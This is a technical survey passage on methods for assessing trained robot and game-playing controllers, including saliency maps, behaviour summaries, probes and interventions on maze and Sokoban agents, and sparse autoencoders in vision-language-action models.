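After training only on demonstrations, the world model in *Cosmos Policy* could not predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The demonstrations were successful, so the model had been trained on few examples of failure. Its predictions improved after training on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites results from a benchmark, MiraBench, showing that realistic-looking predictions can fail to reflect changes that cause failure, or be too optimistic. An assessor should therefore test the forecasts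 on known failures, since accuracy on successful runs is weak evidence that they can predict failure.

A robot can also check its forecasts as it works, although *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) notes that most such systems don't use a prediction again after producing the movements. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) adds a network that compares the predicted images with the camera's latest view partway through a movement. If the network's confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot makes a new plan. This limits how long the robot acts on a wrong forecast, but a cart that predicted an empty passage would already be in the passage when the camera showed the trolley.

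## Showing which inputs mattered and which episodes to watch

Assessors often receive a controller that is already trained, so they cannot ask its designers to build in a concept layer or a forecast. Two kinds of display work without changing the controller. An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most influenced one action. A behaviour summary picks a few short clips out of hours of simulated operation.

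### Blurring part of the picture

A simple way to find out whether a controller uses part of an image is to hide that part and see whether the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, hide it with a blur, because a grey patch would add edges and colours of its own. They make a fully blurred copy A of the image I, and a mask M that is close to 1 at a chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The altered image loses detail only near that point:

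I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

They then give both images to the network and compare the scores u that it computes for each action before turning them into probabilities:

S = ½ × Σ (u(a) − u′(a))²

The sum runs over all actions. A second map uses the change in predicted total reward instead, calculated as ½ × (V − V′)². Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image takes 256 blurs, and the results form a heat map.

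The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which the researchers planted a shortcut. They added a few pixels encoding an expert network's action to the top of each game frame, then trained new networks to imitate the expert. Control networks received random pixels in the same place. All the networks played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because only the networks given the expert's action responded strongly to the added pixels.

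Saliency maps can also suggest where to look for a fault. In MsPacman, some poorly performing networks hardly responded to the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

The blur affects only the current frame, so the map cannot show what a controller with memory is using from earlier frames. If the hospital cart is heading for a lamp that a curtain has just hidden, the map cannot mark the lamp.

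### Isolating the chosen action

The blur score adds up the changes to every action, so it can highlight things that had no effect on which action was chosen. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the engine Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop. Earlier methods mark the white queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap, because removing the queen changes the value of every move.

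Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into proportions that add up to 1:

P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b))

The sum covers all actions b. If â is the chosen action and s′ is the state with something hidden, the drop in the chosen action's share is:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the others, and measures how much hiding the object changes them. The measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical. The final score is high only if Δp is high and D is low:

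K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the cart turns left towards a lit lamp. A trolley stands straight ahead, and a wall clock shows how much time is left in the shift for more deliveries. The table lists the cart's Q-values with each object hidden, and the results of applying both formulas to them.

| Hidden object | Left | Straight | Right | Blur score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
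| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Trolley | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Clock | 0 | −1 | −2 | 6 | 0 |

The blur score ranks the clock highest, although hiding the clock lowers all three Q-values equally and the cart still turns left. SARFA gives the clock a score of zero. It also lowers the trolley's score slightly, because hiding the trolley mainly affects the value of going straight. Puri and colleagues consider such objects irrelevant to the chosen action, but an assessor might disagree, since the cart would have gone straight without the trolley there.

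### Testing the explanations people draw from maps

A map shows where the controller is sensitive, but not why. The blur score is a squared difference, so a lamp highlighted on the map could mean that the cart approaches lit lamps or that it avoids them. People usually supply the reason themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had any further experimental support.

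Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained themselves. They used versions of Atari games in which a researcher can move objects and change the score, so the altered scenes still obey the rules of the game, whereas blurring a patch gives the network a picture the game would never produce.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, where players use a ball to clear a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the tunnel's brightness on the maps changed markedly with its position.

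In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, suggesting that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, by different amounts, usually because it died early. But the score's brightness on the maps stayed close to the original pattern in every case, so an assessor looking only at the maps would not have known which changes harmed the agent most.

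The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies looked brighter when they were close. The researchers moved enemies nearer and farther away and found almost no relationship between distance and brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their Breakout map may still have been accurate and the explanation too general, if the network responded to a tunnel in one place and not in another. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each explanation as a testable claim: an object is bright on the map, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which leads to a particular behaviour. For the cart, the claim might be that it recognises the lit lamp and drives to the bed below it, which can be tested by lighting a different lamp.

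This still works only if the map leads people to suspect the right thing. The Pong maps described earlier did not show that the networks depended on the opponent's paddle.

### Do the maps match the network?

Before interpreting a map, an assessor needs to know whether it reflects the network. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. They first replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the last. That layer affects the action most directly, so randomizing it should greatly change a faithful map, but the maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little. When Huber and colleagues altered the formula to count only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the last layer, which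 supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

A second test starts with a completely hidden image and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly. When the hidden pixels were black, SARFA was the best method for the chosen action on three of the four games. When they were random noise, a map of random values beat every method on two games. The researchers then adjusted SARFA to use noise when making its maps. This version did best on two games in the noise test, but only about as well as a random map in the black test. The maps therefore show how sensitive the network is to one way of hiding parts of an image, which may differ from how things disappear from view in a hospital corridor.

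The tests are also open to question. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, notes that their results depend on the size of the hidden areas and on what replaces them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify a map of a neural network without independent knowledge of how the network works. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every operation is known and gradient-based map methods can be used. So far they have shown only that such checks are feasible. If a method explained the console correctly, that would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the method explains neural networks correctly.

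### Maps for robots and vehicles

Vision-language-action models need different methods because many of them produce each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines attention, the weights with which the network draws on each part of its input, with the sensitivity of the output to those weights, across all the stages. The result is a map of the camera images and a score for each word of the instruction and each reading of the robot's own position.

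To test the maps, they hid or revealed the highest-ranked image patches while a simulated robot worked, choosing the patches afresh each time it planned new movements. They compared the results with those from random regions of the same size and from maps based on attention alone. On the Meta-World benchmark, their maps were the most faithful until so much of the image was hidden or revealed that the methods no longer differed. On the LIBERO benchmark, their maps clearly beat random regions, but beat the attention maps only when more than half of the patches were kept.

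A change in the next movement may not matter to the task, since a robot can often correct itself. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore measures the effect on final success. The method divides one successful run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change. It then reruns the task with some inputs replaced during some phases, for example by an average camera image or an empty instruction. The robot continues from wherever the replacement leads it. An input's importance in a phase is its Shapley value, calculated from success rates with different combinations of inputs.

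In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed between phases, which a single ranking for the whole task would have hidden. The method also identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in movement did.

Testing combinations helps when cues duplicate each other. In the cart's training ward, the lit lamp and the daylight always indicate the same bed. If the cart can use either, hiding one at a time changes nothing and both look unimportant. Hiding both together would reveal that the cart depends on them. But Kim and Park replace whole inputs, such as everything from the wrist camera, so their results do not show which object in the picture mattered. Their method also takes many runs, more than 1,600 for a single task with four inputs, three phases and 128 random orderings.

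Vehicle developers still mostly judge maps by eye. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model on images from seven cameras. The newer version's maps generally concentrated more on key objects and less on sky and buildings. In one scene, they also marked a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at the front left more clearly than the older version's maps did. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue. The developers could test this by removing that person from the scene and checking whether the planned path changes.

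### Choosing which episodes to watch

A map explains one moment, and a cart making ten decisions a second produces 36,000 of them an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments worth watching. They define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

VIPER weights its training examples in almost the same way. HIGHLIGHTS runs the controller in a simulator and calculates this gap at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, and when it finds a more important state, the new clip replaces the least important one. In Amir and Amir's experiments on MsPacman, a summary had five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 games. Each clip continued for ten steps after the important state, and the next could not begin too soon after that. For the cart, such a summary would last 20 seconds.

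Suppose the cart's summary has room for two clips, and the simulator produces these moments in order:

| Moment | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Nurse steps out | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Another nurse steps out | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Cart reaches the lit lamp | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Wet floor | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

The first two moments fill the summary. The moment with the second nurse then replaces the one in the empty corridor. No later moment scores high enough to be included, so the assessor sees the cart brake for a nurse twice but never sees it choose a bed.

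A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, is designed to make the summary more varied by comparing each new state with the most similar one already included. The second nurse scene is now compared with the first and left out because its score is lower, 9.5 against 10. If the lamp scene looks more like the empty corridor than like the nurse scene, it replaces the corridor. The assessor then sees one clip of braking and one of choosing a bed.

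To adjust their map methods, Huber and colleagues needed ten MsPacman states that could stand in for 1,000. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose good ones only when set to pick states that were very different from each other. When the variety requirement was weak, its choices were less representative than random ones.

### Dangers the controller does not recognise

Neither version shows the wet floor. The cart has not learned that it might slip, so it predicts nearly the same reward for every action there, and HIGHLIGHTS ranks the moment as unimportant. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor controllers may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. This is a serious weakness for an assessor, because the summary is least reliable where the controller's predictions are worst. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that clips chosen by Q-value gaps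 tend to show an agent at its best, and looks for other signs that would also reveal its limitations.

The gap can also be large in states where the right move is obvious. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that selecting states by this gap picks out those right next to food. Some later summaries instead use the difference between the best and second-best Q-values, which avoids giving weight to a terrible action that no controller would take. This would not help on the wet floor, where all the values are close together.

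One remedy is to compare the controller with a second one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) builds summaries from states where two agents would act differently. If another cart had learned to slow down on wet floors, the summary would show the assessor the wet-floor scene. Two carts trained in the same dry ward would probably both fail to slow down, so the summary would leave that scene out.

Other methods measure importance from outcomes instead of the controller's own predictions, such as its Q-values. Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask, which trains a second network to replace the controller's actions with random ones wherever this barely affects the final reward. The remaining moments count as critical. StateMask could still miss the wet floor, because if the cart already handles the floor badly, random actions may not reduce the reward much further. Cheng and colleagues also describe methods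 that estimate importance from recorded runs, and note that these are limited for states absent from the recordings.

### Written summaries and questions from the assessor

Clips leave the viewer to work out the agent's general pattern of behaviour. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe that pattern in writing. A program first turns 50 recorded episodes into text describing what the agent could see and what it did at each step. The language model summarises the agent's strategy ten times, and the researchers keep a summary that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

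For an agent that had to avoid moving balls, the summary described unnecessary turns and longer routes when obstacles were close together. The agent succeeded in all 500 test episodes, so its success rate did not reveal this. But the language model can also describe plausible behaviour that did not occur, and it receives only the information in the captions. If the captions leave out daylight, the summary cannot mention that the cart follows it.

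*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the assessor choose which clips to watch. The assessor uses menus prepared by an expert to set conditions for the start of a clip, its end and what happens in between. The system translates these conditions into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. In a driving simulation, an assessor can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The menus for this simulation allow 30,000 queries.

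The search does not use Q-values, so it can find dangers that the controller does not recognise, provided the assessor thinks to search for them. In the game Frogger, the researchers noticed that their agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user can search for every clip in which the agent does this while the road ahead is clear, and look for what the clips have in common.

An assessor of the hospital cart could search for clips that start with the lamp by the door lit and end with the cart at the window bed. A single match would show that the cart sometimes goes to the wrong patient. If the clips all come from the training ward, where the patient who calls is always by the window, the search will find nothing, even if the cart has learned to head for daylight.

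## Finding goals and plans inside a trained network

A cart that follows a lamp and one that follows daylight may behave identically in every recording, but their networks must differ in how they compute their activations, the internal numbers a network produces while processing an input. Researchers examine activations with probes, which read information from them, and interventions, which change them.

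### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a separate, simple model that researchers train after the network is finished. To build one for the cart, they would run the network on many scenes, save the activations from one layer, and label each scene with the fact they want to find, such as whether the lamp over bed 3 is lit. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results:

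score = w · g

Here g is the list of activations and w the list of weights. If there are several possible answers, each has its own weights, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. A probe this simple can compute very little, so if it succeeds on new scenes, the network must already have done most of the computation.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the probe is an analyst's tool and plays no part in the network's behaviour. Because the lit lamp appears in the camera image, the cart's inner layers may contain traces of it even if the cart steers by daylight. A probe for the lamp could also succeed in the training ward by detecting daylight instead, just as a concept detector could.

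To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene. They leave the camera image alone, change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, and watch what the network does. If the cart turns towards bed 3 when they write "lamp 3 is lit" into its activations, that information affects its steering. One way to do this is to make the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

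g′ = g + w × (α − w · g) / (w · w)

Suppose a layer has two activations, g = (0.2, 1), and the probe's weights are w = (2, 1), so the score is w · g = 1.4. To raise the score to 6, researchers add α × w to g, with α = 0.92, which gives (2.04, 1.92). If α is too low, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too high, the activations move far from any that occurred in training and the behaviour becomes erratic. Researchers therefore compare the results with those of random edits of a similar size.

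*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* cites an experiment on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. When researchers edited the network's internal record of the board, its predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board, even though the list of moves had not changed. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information in several places.

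### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

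They began with statistics on behaviour, which required no access to the network's internals. They took about 5,200 mazes with a fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a person who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
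- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance grew, so its choice of destination depends partly on the layout. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

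Mini and colleagues conclude that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the mouse, because the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese appeared to affect which path it took, even though it has to walk around walls. The evidence is fairly weak, since the effect had the same direction in only 9 of the 13 networks they compared.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese is.

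To test this, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of those 11 channels into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the copied activations changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

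The researchers could also redirect the mouse by manually setting one of 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the maze location corresponding to that activation. This worked best when the location was near the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner. The researchers scored each edit by the typical per-step probability that the mouse follows the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also affect the mouse through parts of the network that the researchers did not find.

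In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved around. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese and usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. This suggests that the 11 channels, which the researchers call "goal representations", may only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there.

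That distinction would help an assessor. These channels respond to cheese in various parts of the maze, which suggests that when the mouse walks past the cheese, detection is not the main problem. If the hospital found the same pattern in its cart, a better lamp detector would probably not help.

However, the researchers found channels only for the intended goal, and an assessor would worry more about the unintended one, the corner. They could strengthen the mouse's tendency to go to the corner by adding a difference between two sets of activations, but subtracting that difference did not weaken the tendency. They had also chosen this network because tests with moved cheese had already revealed its fault.

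### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. The agent has three layers of memory, which it updates three times before each move. Earlier work showed that such agents solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This improvement looks like a result of planning, but it could have another cause.

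Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store any plan square by square. They gave each square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". They assigned the labels after each game by looking back at what the agent did.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. Each probe read only the 32 activations for a single square in one layer. To check that the probes were not working out the answers themselves, they trained other probes on the board the agent observes, and these did far worse. Letting the probes read the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, so the information about a square is stored at that square.

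When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, the first route would have pushed a box into a corridor, blocking the agent's way to another box. After further updates, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided this. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later moves, although nothing on the board had changed.

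They also built puzzles around a corridor, with a box and a target at the far end and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the puzzles with the shortest corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. In the examples the researchers drew, the route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's first push changed once the route reached the entrance. Ordinary tests would show that the agent fails when corridors are long, and the arrows suggest that this happens because it moves before its plan is complete.

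To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 puzzles in which the agent can take a short or a long path, and normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short path, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same for the route of a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle the long way.

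| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe edit | Agent's path: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits varied widely in their results, but the probe edits were clearly more successful overall. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the stored plan, at least in puzzles built for this test.

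### When a good probe has little effect

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on their own agent of the same design, using difficult standard puzzles and trying to change individual moves. They rated the probes by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Edits that changed the move as intended |
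|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |

The second probe predicts the agent's moves fairly well but gives almost no control over them. An assessor who looked only at the prediction score could easily conclude that the probe shows what drives the agent. Many of the failed box edits would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

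The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. An assessor could use such a forecast to stop a simulated run before an irreversible push and examine the plan that led to it.

The probe also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plans were worse at the start of these loops than at similar points in other games (an F1 of 51 against 68) and then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a game removed about 75% of the early loops. Most of the loops seem to give the agent time to finish its plan, even though they look like a fault from the outside. If developers trained them away without providing that time another way, the agent might make more irreversible mistakes.

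### How the network extends a plan

Probes show a plan changing, but not what changes it. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this process through the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by hand and found 59 "path channels". In most of these, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in one particular direction. This makes it possible to read the plan without a probe. The network builds it as follows:

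1. **Start.** Weights that detect boxes, targets and the agent produce high values in the path channels near them.
2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy a high value to the next square along. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. The kernels for turning are weaker, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go straight on.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route grow.
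4. **Choose.** If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested parts of this account by intervening on the network. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at obstacles positive, the neighbouring part of the route survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent moves. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

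Editing the path channels also gave more control than editing with probes. For the agent's own moves, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe edits under the more generous test. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes put some of their weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

Studying the circuit revealed a preference that ordinary tests would probably miss. The agent prefers whichever route first connects a box to a target, which is normally the shorter one. Its path channels do not represent a route's length, although one would expect it to have learned to prefer short routes because it loses reward with every step. To test this, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the 13-step route over the 7-step one. This is a single constructed puzzle and the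 preference is harmless, but it shows how reading a circuit can distinguish two rules that nearly always lead to the same behaviour.

The analysis also helped explain a failure on large boards. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, so distant boxes and targets never connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide, instead of 15. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck on a wrong route.

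### What remains unexplained

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, makes it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. An assessor should take this seriously, because it could be a sign that the agent has learned a shortcut.

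Researchers also disagree about whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues describe its method as a search from both ends. The 2024 study looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this way. The 2025 study argues that the strength of the path channels works somewhat like a value. It calls the agent a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The dispute is partly about definitions, since all three studies conclude that the agent stores a plan and acts on it.

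### How much expert work this takes

Much of the work in these studies was manual, though none of them reports how many hours it took. Mini and colleagues found their channels by eye and tuned the strength of their edit on one maze. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the agent might use and design puzzles to test them. For the circuit account, people had to label every channel. When the researchers automated part of the labelling, they found similar path channels in four other training runs, but the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones only moderately well (an F1 of 73.7).

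AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best at probing and less well at interventions, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

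The study by Bush and colleagues was already public, so the underlying models may have been trained on it. But simple recall is unlikely to explain the result, because other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings. The newest models in the team date from April 2026, and later ones may do better. For now, an assessor could use such agents to suggest what to probe, but would still need an expert to check the interventions.

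### Why these cases may be favourable

In both games, the network's activations form a grid that matches the board, so researchers can tell which square a high value in a channel refers to. A robot's camera moves, and objects overlap and change size in its image, so a position in the activations does not correspond to a fixed place in the room.

The games also make it easy to decide what to look for. A Sokoban agent can move in only four directions, and a few labels on each square describe a complete plan, while the hospital cart's plan might involve speeds, nurses' movements and whether doors will open. Researchers can also build any maze they need and run the agent in it thousands of times, which is impossible in a working ward.

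The networks in these studies are also much smaller than most recent vision-language-action models, which have billions of parameters. The maze network has 3.5 million, and the Sokoban network in the circuit study has 1.29 million. A larger network can be harder to steer even in a simple world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, as it moved around grid worlds. Probes could read information about the grid from the model's activations, but changing the activations in a single layer did not easily change its actions, which suggests that the information is spread over many layers. Labelling every channel by hand is not realistic in models with billions of parameters, which is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in large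 robot models.

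## Sparse features and activation tests in robot foundation models

Each layer of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, computes 4,096 activations for every token. A token is one patch of the camera image, one word of the instruction or one part of the coming movement. Most of these activations have no clear meaning on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has activations and so encodes each one as a mixture of many activations. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to undo this mixing.

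### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder rewrites a list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of fixed directions called features:

f = ReLU(W · x + b)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ × uᵢ

In the first line, ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is on. In the second, uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions on a large set of recorded activations, without any labels, to minimise:

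|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer in the hospital cart's network had only two activations, and training had found four directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Lamp lit | (1, 0) |
| Person ahead | (0, 1) |
| Turning left next | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Daylight | (0.8, −0.6) |

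Activations of (1.2, 1.6) can be described perfectly as either 1.2 of "lamp lit" plus 1.6 of "person ahead", or 2 of "turning left next". The first description totals 2.8 and the second totals 2. Training favours the lower total, so it favours f = (0, 0, 2, 0), which has only one nonzero number.

The shortest description may still be wrong. If the cart's network had computed the lamp and the person separately, the autoencoder would produce a feature for a left turn that the network never represented. Each feature therefore needs to be tested as a hypothesis about the network.

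Real autoencoders are much larger. One for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for any one token. Many researchers drop the second penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values, often 64.

### Naming features and testing the names

Researchers name a feature in a language model by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. A robot model outputs movements, so Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, compared each feature's activity with the camera recording. They call a feature interpretable if its activity consistently rises and falls with a recognisable event or sight. In random samples from OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0, 95 of 120 features met this standard. One feature peaks at each grasp and each placement, so it peaks twice when the robot moves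 one object and four times when it moves two.

Such a match is only a correlation. To test it, researchers clamp the feature (hold it at a high value while the robot works) or add its direction to the activations, then check whether the robot behaves as the feature's name suggests. Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. In three tasks, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket out of the way. But many other features with equally clear patterns had little or unpredictable effect.

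Researchers can also steer robots without sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* describes directions for speed and movement inside π0 and OpenVLA, and shows that steering along them changes the behaviour of simulated and real arms without retraining. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use linear probes to find such directions. These methods require researchers to choose a quantity in advance, whereas an autoencoder can also find ones they did not expect.

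The difficulty is deciding which of thousands of features to test. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, automate the choice. A program finds the points where the gripper's path changes, groups similar ones into events such as a grasp or a release, and looks for features that spike or switch at those moments. The researchers then set each of the best-matching features to zero, one at a time, and ran the robot on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks described earlier. They did the same with the features that were most active overall and with random ones. The table shows average success rates for three of the layers they tested:

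| Part of the network | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, the features that match events clearly matter more than the others. In π0.5's action expert, which generates the movements, removing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from working, so the test reveals little about what each feature means. The event features also affected other tasks about as much as they affected the tasks they came from.

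Smaller changes can be more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in the action expert by half, the robot lifted a bowl about 7 cm higher and still completed all 20 trials, so the success rate alone would have shown no effect. However, another feature that raised the bowl by 6 cm came from the random sample, so the ranking was not needed to find it.

### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

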